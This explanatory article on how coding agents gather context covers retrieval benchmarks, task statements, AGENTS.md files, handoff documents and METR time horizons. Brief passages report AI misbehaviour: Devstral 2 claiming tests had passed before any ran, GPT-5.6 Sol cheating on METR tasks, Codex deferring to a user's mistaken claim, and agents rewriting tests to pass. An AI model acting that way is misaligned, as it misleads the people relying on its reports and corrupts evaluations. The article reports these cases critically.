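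Qin and Xie also ran fixed retrieval on the same samples. On 17% of them, an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranked a needed file in its top 20 when Codex with GPT-5.4 had touched none. On another 10%, the agent found a needed file that the embedding search had missed. The comparison favors the embedding search, since twenty files are far more than the agent opened, but the results still support giving agents an index as an extra tool. For failing tests, a repository map did best, with a needed file in its top 20 for 90% of the samples.

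Sometimes the repository doesn't contain the answer. The benchmark includes 50 real issues whose solution lay elsewhere, for example in another library or in correcting a mistake by the user, and 32 artificial cases that pair an issue with the wrong repository. Qin and Xie tested fixed search methods on these cases with a rule that returned nothing if the best match scored too low. With one keyword method, the rule rejected all 32 artificial cases but only 34% of the real ones. When they tuned the rule on real cases alone, it made every method worse overall because it also rejected too many searches that had a good answer. A search score can reveal an obvious mismatch between an issue and a repository, but it seems a poor guide to whether a plausible issue has its solution somewhere else.

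Tasks in *Agent Retrieval Bench* end when the agent has chosen its files, so its miss rates don't show how often bug fixes fail. An agent can find every needed file and still write a bad patch.

### From the right file to the right fix

*SWE-Explore*, from June 2026, tests the connection between finding and fixing more directly. For each of 848 issues from 203 repositories, search methods must return a ranked list of code regions within a fixed number of lines. The benchmark counts code as needed if other agents consulted it when they solved the same issue. Search scores correlated strongly with successful repairs. This doesn't establish that better search caused the repairs, and the definition of needed code favours methods that behave like the successful agents, but it is better evidence than a table of five harnesses. Modern methods were good at finding files, and the best ones differed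 mainly in how many of the needed lines they covered and how well they ranked them.

An agent that finds the right file can still have a lot of searching to do within it. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, the median needed file had 515 lines, while the median stretch of labelled evidence had 27.

*RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this last part of the search with seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, on 560 issues from Python projects. A model succeeded if its top five guesses included everything that the real fix changed. Using only a shell, the models found all the changed files on 73% of the issues on average, but all the changed functions on only 44%. In 44% to 58% of the function-level failures, depending on the model and the tools, the agent reached the correct file but picked the wrong function.

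The researchers attribute many of these failures to "premature anchoring", in which the agent settles on a prominent function, such as the one that first receives a request, before looking at its neighbours. Their remedy groups search results by file and shows a short outline of the rest of each file. This raised function-level success to 56% on average, compared with 48% for an ordinary embedding search tool. They haven't tested whether it also produces better patches.

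Embedding search alone struggles much more with this kind of work. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the relevant code appeared in a model's top 100 results. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share was 96.9% on conventional code-search tests, but 48.0% for the code that a real change had to edit and 41.5% for the wider context that helps in making the change. In one Django task, the change affected a single piece of code, but the benchmark lists 58 pieces of useful context. Training the model on past pull requests raised the two lower figures to 66.4% and 61.4%, so part of the weakness comes from the data embedding models are usually trained on.

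### What irrelevant text does to a model

If missing code is worse than extra code, an agent might seem better off reading as much as its context window allows. Part of the reason it isn't lies in how models read. Before writing each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token influences the result. In the standard design, the weights come from scores s and always add up to 1:

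weight(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

The sum runs over everything in the context. In a simplified example where each line of code is one item, a needed line that scores 5 gets 67% of the weight alongside ten irrelevant lines that score 2 each, and 17% alongside a hundred. Real models compute many such sets of weights and learn to give useless text very low scores, so the dilution is usually milder. Code that looks relevant is harder to ignore, and large projects are full of near-identical code. Ten near-copies of the needed line that score 4 each would reduce its weight to 21%.

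Claude 2 solved fewer SWE-bench issues as its keyword search returned more files, which fits this explanation, but those results date from 2023. More recently, Chai and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B the same search results in different layouts. One layout included detailed outlines of the files, and another gave a compact outline that the agent could expand. The agent found the right functions for 52.1% of the issues with the compact layout, compared with 47.0% with the detailed one, and used 16% fewer tokens. With a layout that had file names but no outlines, it reached only 32.6%. The compact layout also included hints about what to inspect next, so its advantage may not come entirely from having less text.

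Qin and Xie ran a small experiment that points partly the other way. They ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on 45 search tasks, sometimes giving it a randomly chosen file it didn't need. With the extra file, the average F1 of its file selections rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, but its selection got worse on 33% of the tasks and better on 27%. It also made 8.5 tool calls on average instead of 3.7. The useless file seems to have prompted it to search longer, which sometimes helped. For a recent model, a little irrelevant text may mostly add time and expense. The added text averaged only about 2,400 tokens, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent has read a hundred times as much.

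Sam-Bodden (2026) argues in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* that an agent can now hold a whole repository in its context window but that most of its reading is wasted. If so, agents need to get better at deciding what to leave out, because a bigger window will not fix the problem.

### Newer models and unfamiliar code

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and later models may well find more of the code they need. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, on work that spans several repositories. It measures how many tasks they complete and how many tokens, steps and dollars they use, but not how much of the needed code they find.

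Agents may, however, find the right context less often in private code than in the benchmarks, which use public projects that often appear in models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports an experiment that changed how such projects look to an agent without changing what the code does. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that agents resolved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more steps, and they used over 80% of the extra steps to explore the project and locate the relevant code rather than to edit or test.

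In *ContextBench*, Devstral 2 responded to a Django issue with 107 actions at once, including a report that the tests had passed, before the harness had run anything. The researchers suspect that the model had seen benchmark tasks in training. Models have no such head start on a company's own code, so recall there will probably be lower than these studies found.

### What a person can add by pointing to a file

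Qin and Xie's experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a good pointer helps. The F1 of the agent's final selection was 0.32 when it started with nothing and 0.63 when it started with the needed files already in its context, with about as many tool calls. Part of this gain is automatic, because the agent was given the answer. It was also given all the labelled files, while a developer will often remember only one. Starting with files chosen by a simple keyword method raised F1 to 0.40, so a partly correct pointer seems to help too. All these figures come from a single run of each task.

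A wrong pointer can send the agent on a long detour, as the random files did. A developer who is guessing should probably say so and leave the agent free to look elsewhere.

The failures in these studies suggest that naming the function is more useful than naming only the file, since many searches reach the right file but go wrong there. Mentioning code that the agent has no obvious reason to open also seems to help. Someone who knew Django could have told OpenHands that each database has its own version of the time-zone code. In the earlier online shop example, a colleague who remembered that changing an address recalculates the total could have pointed the agent to `shipping.py`.

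People who don't know where the fault is can still pass on exact details. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote bug reports as the short, casual requests that developers tend to type, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 45.1% of the code that needed editing, down from 48.0%. In their tests, shorter requests helped only if they kept details such as error messages, web addresses and the names of functions and fields. Pasting in the original error message takes a few seconds and gives the agent something to search for.

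A person may also know that the fault is outside the repository. If the payment provider changed its service last night, telling the agent so in one sentence can keep it from searching the shop's code for a bug that isn't there, and perhaps from changing code that works.

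## What must people still tell the agent?

An agent working on the online shop's lost discounts can discover that a call in `shipping.py` leaves out the discount code. But somebody at the shop has to decide what should happen when a code expires between the customer entering it and paying, and tell the agent. At present `apply_discount` charges the full price in that case, and the agent can't discover whether that is the shop's policy or an oversight.

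An agent can learn from the repository which functions call each other, which libraries the project uses and how to run its tests, but seldom why someone wants a change or what matters most to them. If a shop needs complaints about its totals to stop before a sale on Friday, a small patch is best, but if it plans to sell abroad next year, it may prefer to rebuild how it calculates them. Reviewers may reject any new library without having a written rule against it. Code also rarely shows which options a team rejected, so an agent may replace a hand-written date parser with the library the team dropped last year. A team may not count a pricing change as done until someone has told the support staff.

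### One vague request, rewritten

In an invented example, a support team writes only "Some customers lose their discount at checkout" in an issue. A developer who has never opened `shipping.py` could still turn that into a usable task statement.

| Part | What the developer writes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A customer who enters a valid discount code pays the reduced price, whatever details they edit before paying. Support gets several complaints a week. | A fix for one complaint that leaves other ways to lose the discount |
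| Constraints | If a code expires during checkout, honour it. Discounts never apply to delivery. The mobile app also calls `apply_discount`, so keep its arguments as they are. | A guess at the shop's policy, or a change that breaks software outside the repository |
| Exclusions | Don't alter past orders, because the accounts team is handling refunds. Don't tidy up unrelated code. | Damage to real records, or a change too large to check easily |
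| Acceptance checks | A £100 order with 10% off and £5 delivery costs £95, and still costs £95 after the customer edits the address or payment card. Without a code it costs £105. The existing tests pass unedited. | An agent that stops at the first plausible fix, or rewrites a test to make it pass |

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests that developers had typed at the start of real sessions with coding agents, and found that 88% stated the problem and little else. The researchers then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to a similar level of detail, and seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average.

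They also varied what each request contained. Stating the desired behaviour raised success by 8 points for bug fixes, and stating the motivation raised it by up to 7 points for new features. Only 5% of the real requests included this information. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the software environment made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent can often work these out by running the code. The models included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may infer more of what a request leaves out.

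Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, seem at first to disagree. They removed details from SWE-bench issues and found that an agent's success fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 cases. In their analysis, success depended most on information about the error, then on details of how to implement the fix, while expected behaviour mattered less. But Kim and colleagues never removed the observed failure from their requests, so the two results fit together. A person should first describe exactly what went wrong, then say what should happen instead. (The ranking in *Asking What Matters* is only a rough guide, because the margins of error overlap.)

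### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent could make up for missing details in a request by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents shortened issues while a second model, which had the full issue, played the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned doing so.

The researchers then mixed full and shortened issues to see whether agents would ask only when they needed to. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask 74% of the time when the instructions merely allowed questions, and 89% when they called questions critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions.

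Answers to the models' questions helped a good deal. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full descriptions. It explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per issue, mostly about behaviour. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. Deepseek-v2 often asked for implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

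These models are old, but newer ones also miss gaps, at least when the gaps are hard to see. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 coding and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps. Some requirements were missing, some were ambiguous, and some contradicted each other (for example, two sources disagreed about an administrator's privileges). Agents could get the missing information from a tool if they asked a specific enough question. With three attempts per task, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 67% to 85% of the coding tasks when given full information, but on only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it.

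The fall is so steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass a task. The best model filled about 36% of the gaps on the coding tasks. If its chances of filling each gap were independent, it would fill all four gaps in a task only about 2% of the time (0.36⁴). Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that models could pass by guessing, so performance should fall less on ordinary work.

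In their test of timing, Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps on the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before inspecting its environment will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 larger projects, adapted from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each cost the client at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. It passed only if the software met every acceptance test.

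| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request and the project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap for both models. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how the tests would call the software, since the requirements covered these details and no agent could reliably guess them. The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

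These results are optimistic because the client was simulated. It had a complete list of requirements, answered at once and had another model checking its replies, whereas real clients may not have decided what they want yet. The agent also had instructions to clarify critical details. People delegating ordinary work can at least give a similar instruction, telling the agent to look through the code first and then ask about any business rule it can't find there.

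People can also give an agent wrong information. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a simulated user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Codex never mentioned it and went along with the user. Six replies per agent is a small sample, but relying on an agent to correct a mistaken request would be unwise.

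### Instructions that outlast one task

Some information applies to every task in a project, so developers store it where the agent can find it. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the main ways to do this in Claude Code, and most other agents have similar ones.

A context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions, such as "we use yarn, not npm" (two programs that install JavaScript libraries). A rule can apply only to certain files, such as shell scripts. A skill is a folder of instructions, documents or scripts for one kind of work, with a short description that helps the model decide when to open it. Agents can also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools and data. For example, an agent connected to the issue tracker Jira can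 read an old discussion that explains a past decision, if somebody recorded the explanation there.

| Method | Who usually writes it | When the agent reads it | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | The project's developers, or an agent that drafts it for them | At the start of every session | The whole file, in every model call |
| Rule for certain files | The project's developers | When it opens a matching file | The rule, from then on |
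| Skill | The developers, or someone who shares it with them | When the model or the user chooses it | A short description always, the rest only after opening |
| Connection to a tracker or documents | The service's provider or the developers | When the model calls one of its tools | Tool descriptions, plus whatever comes back |

Skills save tokens, but the model may fail to open one when it should. A context file avoids that problem because the harness always loads it. The model may still ignore an instruction in the file, and the Thoughtworks article warns against believing that any such text can "ensure" an outcome. If something must happen every time, such as running a formatter after each edit, developers can use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point.

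### What the AGENTS.md study found

Makers of coding agents recommend context files, and many agents can write one automatically. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed context files, and added 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench whose repositories had none.

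Four agent-model pairs attempted each task once with no context file and once with a file the agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. They solved these percentages of the new tasks.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
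| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points here and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, a gain at least as large as theirs would still occur by chance about one time in five.

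The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 percentage points (62.0% to 57.8%). The paper's introduction gives the advantage as 7%, which is the relative difference. The result is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.038), but it is one of four comparisons, so it isn't strong evidence.

The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. Little of the increase seems to come from the length of the files. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens. Claude Code took about 45 steps per task and resent the file with each one, which adds up to about 38,000 tokens, most of them usually billed at the lower price for repeated text. Longer files also didn't clearly cost more than shorter ones. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the extra cost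 to agents following the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests and read more code.

The agents followed instructions well. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the repository's layout, which most generated files and 8 of the 12 developers' files included, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. This may be because agents can find those files by searching, or because the project's documentation already describes the layout. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average.

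In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller test with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. He too found that the files had no measurable effect on success, though with so few tasks he could easily have missed even a large one. In the near misses he examined by hand, the agents had wired up a check incorrectly or chosen the wrong design, mistakes that no general file about the project would have prevented.

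Still, neither study gives a team good reason to delete its context file. Both count a task as solved if its tests pass, but many instructions cover things that tests don't check. If a team wants its developers to use uv and the agent does so, the file has worked, even if the success rate stays the same. The same goes for naming conventions or a ban on new libraries. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result covers only five tasks, but a short warning can bring this kind of benefit.

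It is probably best to leave the overview out of the context file and include only facts that an agent would otherwise get wrong. Time spent on the task description may help more. When Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench Lite issues as fuller descriptions, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the real fix, so a person who doesn't yet know the answer can't expect as large a gain. The 138 new tasks had equally full descriptions, so the context files may have had less to add.

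### Detailed prompts and few tools at Spotify

Spotify deliberately puts most of the context for its coding agents into the prompt, according to its *Background Coding Agents* (November 2025). The agents carry out migrations, which make the same kind of change across many repositories. One example is replacing AutoValue, a Java library for defining simple data classes, with records, a feature later added to Java itself.

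Users of the company's first in-house agent had to pick the files with a search command. A search that was too broad overwhelmed the context window, and one that was too narrow left out what the agent needed. The agent was limited to 10 turns, and changes that spread across several files often used them all. The company then moved to Claude Code, which it had used for about 50 migrations by the time of the article.

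Claude Code can search for its own context, but Spotify limits the tools it can use. The agent has a tool that runs formatters and tests and summarises the results, a restricted version of Git (the program that records a repository's history), and a few permitted shell commands, including ripgrep. It has no dedicated tools for code search or documentation, so users have to put the relevant information in the prompt or have another agent gather it beforehand. The engineers accept that more tools would let the agent handle more ambiguous tasks, but each tool adds another way for a run to go wrong. By contrast, they can keep a long, fixed prompt under version control and test it before using it widely.

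Some users wrote prompts so general that the agent had to guess what they wanted. Others tried to cover every case, and their prompts failed as soon as the agent met something unexpected. The engineers found that Claude Code worked better when the prompt described the final state and let the agent choose the steps. They recommend a few code examples, one change per prompt and a goal that the agent can verify, preferably with tests. A prompt should also state when to do nothing. Otherwise, an agent asked to introduce Java records may try to do so in a repository whose Java version is too old to support them.

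This approach suits migrations because one carefully written prompt can serve hundreds of repositories. For a single bug with an unknown cause, gathering the context in advance would mean doing much of the agent's work. Spotify also reports no comparison with a less restricted agent, and its engineers admit they are "flying mostly by intuition".

### Writing a full specification first

Some developers write a specification rather than just a task statement. It describes the required behaviour in enough detail to build and check the software. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, distinguishes three levels of commitment to the specification. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides the first version of the code. In "spec-anchored" work, the team updates it alongside the code. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification and generate the code from it.

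The SWE-Clar results support writing more down, since both models did far better with complete requirements than after asking their own questions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds the economic argument that deciding what to build and checking the result take up more of the work now that agents write code quickly, and that models can draft specifications too. It cites a BMW study in which a model turned tickets into structured test scenarios in under five minutes and practitioners, by their own estimates, often saved a full day per feature. Somebody still had to check that the scenarios expressed what the team wanted.

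The main objection to writing a long specification first is that people often don't know all the requirements in advance. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 30% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 likewise found most of the gaps in its database tasks only by looking at the database. A specification written before anyone has explored the problem may therefore cover the wrong questions in great detail.

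*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) draws on 266 repositories and interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for spec-driven development. The practitioners found agents more reliable with specifications, but they spent more time on planning and review, and they used the method mainly for new features. Many specifications included implementation details, which may help the agent at first but go out of date as the code changes. The practitioners mostly compared the specifications with the code when they finished a change rather than later on.

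For the discount bug, the four-part statement is enough, because a developer can read the resulting patch in a few minutes and correct a wrong guess. A full specification is easier to justify when a wrong guess would be expensive, for example if the shop were replacing its whole payment system. Even then, an agent can usefully explore the existing code and list its questions before anyone writes the final version. If the team keeps the document afterwards, someone has to update it, or a later agent may follow a rule that the shop has abandoned.

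## How does an agent carry a long task from research to finished code?

Suppose the online shop must rebuild how it calculates totals so that it can sell abroad. The change affects prices, tax, delivery, refunds and emails. An agent that kept all that code in its context, along with its own edits and test results, could run out of room long before it finished. Developers therefore split long tasks into stages, each of which produces a document that a new session can start from.

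### Research, plan and implementation

| Stage | What the agent reads | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The task statement, then any code, tests, history and documentation that seem relevant | A note on how the system works now, which files matter and what is still unclear |
| Plan | The research note and the main files it names | A list of changes in order, with the tests that should pass after each one |
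| Implementation | The plan and the files for the current step | Code, tests and a record of what is finished |

During research, the agent changes nothing. For the shop, it might find that four files calculate totals and that the accounts team's software reads one file's output every night. The planning session needs those two facts, but not the hundreds of search results behind them.

By the end of the research, the context also contains failed searches, long logs and wrong guesses. A developer who writes on slhck.info noticed that sessions full of such material became unreliable. In one, Claude Opus got the developer's username wrong in a file path. A new session that starts from the plan has the conclusions without the clutter, and it can use a different model. If the code turns out badly, the developer can restart from the plan without repeating the research.

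The plan has to be complete for this to work, because the new session has no other information about the job. A scientist at Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre, credits detailed planning files with the biggest improvement in their work with agents, and wants each file to include the proposed code changes in full. A plan can be this specific because it comes after the agent's research. Spotify advises leaving the steps to Claude Code, but that advice is for prompts its users write before an agent has looked at any of the repositories.

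### Correcting a plan before it becomes code

The shop's plan might take a £10 voucher off the price before tax when the shop wants it taken off the final price. On an order of £100 plus 20% tax, the customer would then pay £108 instead of £110. Someone who notices the mistake in the plan can fix it by changing one sentence.

If nobody notices until the code is finished, the same mistake may be in the basket, the checkout, the refunds and the emails. The tests won't catch it, because the agent wrote them to expect £108, and a later agent may take them as evidence of the shop's policy. Somebody then has to find everything affected by the wrong rule, including any orders customers have already placed.

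This is why the developer at slhck.info steps in after the research, before any major design decision, at each handoff and before a release, and leaves most of the rest to agents. For a one-line fix, though, reading the patch is quicker than reading a plan. Some problems also appear only when the code runs. Agents now write code with so little effort that building a small part of a plan and throwing it away can be the best way to test the plan.

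### What a subagent saves

An agent can hand the research to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a short report. The Fred Hutch article shows how Claude Code divided a 200,000-token window in one session with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions, tool descriptions and other standing material took up 34,300 tokens. Claude Code reserved another 45,000 for compaction, which replaces the history with a summary when space runs out. That left 120,700 tokens for the work.

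Suppose the research for the shop's new totals means reading 120,000 tokens of code and search results.

| | The agent reads everything itself | A subagent reads it and reports back |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Standing material | 34,300 | 34,300 |
| Reserve for compaction | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Research | 120,000 | 2,000 |
| Left for the plan and the code | 700 | 118,700 |

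The first agent can't open another file of ordinary length without compacting its history, while the second has nearly all of its working space left. Turning compaction off would free the reserve for both agents, leaving the first with 45,700 tokens and the second with 163,700.

The subagent still has to read all 120,000 tokens, so the saving comes from what the harness resends afterwards. Over 40 more model calls by the main agent with compaction off, the harness resends 4.8 million tokens of research if the main agent did the reading and 80,000 if the subagent did. The difference in cost is large even at the lower price for repeated text.

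But the main agent loses 118,000 tokens of detail. If the report omits the accounts team's software, the main agent can't tell that anything is missing and may plan a change that breaks that software. It can ask for more detail, but only about something it already suspects was left out.

Subagents also help less when there is little to read. GitHub Next's *Repo Mind* describes code-analysis tools that agents rarely chose to use on two versions of SWE-bench. When the developers wrapped these tools in a subagent, performance did not improve, and the coordination added overhead. Most tasks in those benchmarks are fixes to a single issue, so a separate researcher could save the main agent less reading than it would in rebuilding the shop's totals.

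### Compaction, notes and handoff documents

Compaction is the most convenient way to continue when the context fills up, because the session continues automatically. The user can also say what the summary should keep. But the model writes the summary before it is clear what will matter later, so it may drop the exact wording of an error or the reason for rejecting a design. The developer at slhck.info used compaction often at first, then gave it up for long tasks because it was too hard to see which assumptions the summary had kept.

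Agents can avoid some of this loss by saving notes on disk. Recent versions of Claude Code try to keep large command outputs in files and search them when needed, so that a 20,000-token test log with one useful line doesn't fill the context. The full text remains available, but the agent has to reopen it at the right time. Notes also go out of date, for example when an agent marks a step as finished and a later edit breaks it.

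A handoff document is a note that one session writes for the next. The version described at slhck.info restates the original goal, summarises the work so far, lists the important files, and describes the current state and next steps. The developer added a list of "undocumented gotchas", which are constraints and dead ends the agent discovered that appear nowhere in the repository. The agent stores the document alongside the code, where a person can read and correct it before the next session starts.

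That chance to intervene is the main advantage of a handoff over compaction. A handoff still loses whatever the first agent didn't think worth writing down. It can also make a guess look like a fact. If the first agent writes that the accounts software no longer uses the old totals, the next agent doesn't see how weak the evidence was. Such errors would be easier to catch if the first agent included the command or file that supports each important claim.

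### Repo Prompt's context builder

Repo Prompt separates research from reasoning more strictly than most tools. Its context builder uses an agent such as Claude Code or Codex to explore the repository, but not to solve the problem. In Product Hunt's *Repo Prompt*, Eric Provencher explains that the agent picks out the relevant files, trims them to their most relevant sections, and writes a prompt that states the task and describes how the parts of the code fit together.

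The application then gives this dense prompt to a second model, which Provencher calls an oracle. The oracle can't use tools. It reads the whole prompt at once and returns a design, a review or a plan, which other agents can carry out. He writes on Repo Prompt's blog that this lets the model use its tokens to work on the problem instead of finding out what it involves. He also credits the method with keeping the application's own code maintainable.

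The arrangement automates what he once did by hand for o1 Pro, and it has the same weakness. If the builder misses `shipping.py`, the oracle can't look for it. The open-source edition reduces this risk by letting users inspect and change the selection before sending it, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. But users can spot a missing file only if they know it matters. An agent that can still search and run code seems safer for a bug with an unknown cause, while the oracle suits a design decision where most of the facts are already known.

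### How errors add up

Even with good notes, long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is:

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing 100 steps without an error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a shorter example, in which an agent with a 95% success rate per step completes all 20 steps 36% of the time. To finish 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten, an agent would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

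Agents can make mistakes and still finish a task correctly, because they can notice and fix them. A compiler reports a misspelt function name, and a failing test shows that a total is wrong. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of finishing a 100-step task without one then rises from 37% to about 90%. Better checks can therefore help as much as a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

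The independence assumption can also be too optimistic. A wrong voucher rule in the plan causes the same error in every step that follows it, and an agent that checks its code against the plan won't notice. Later steps can break earlier ones, which the formula doesn't allow for.

### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. A 50% horizon of five hours means the agent should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. The agent may need much less time, so the figure doesn't show how long it can run unattended.

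METR gives an agent many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is one half), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

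Metavert copied the following values from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
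| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% horizons are about 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% ones. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, the ratio would be only about 3 (ln 2 / ln 1.25). So length seems to explain only part of why agents fail. An agent has little trouble with some tasks that take an expert a day, but fails some hour-long ones because they contain something it can't do.

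Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the 50% horizon is the wrong number for deciding what to delegate. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 95% gives a horizon of roughly half an hour. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability a person needs.

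The longest horizons are also very uncertain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, so the suite has few tasks that a strong model might fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR, where she works, has often had to estimate how long people take on long tasks instead of measuring it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR gave no firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks.

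The trend is clearer than any single value. On METR's fit, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. But the same proportional increase doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

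*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer measurements, published on 20 November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The values in the table predate this update.

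Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's overstate what agents can do at work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He attributes the overstatement to the need for tasks that a program can mark, which favours tidy tasks. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of work. Agents are likely to do worse on untidy tasks than METR's figures suggest.

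### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Two much-discussed projects from 2026 far exceeded the task lengths in METR's table. One involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that Claude Code depends on. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free memory themselves. Mistakes in this caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers about a year.

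In May 2026, Sumner rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, as the only engineer supervising. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun and employs him, so he is describing his employer's product, but he gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

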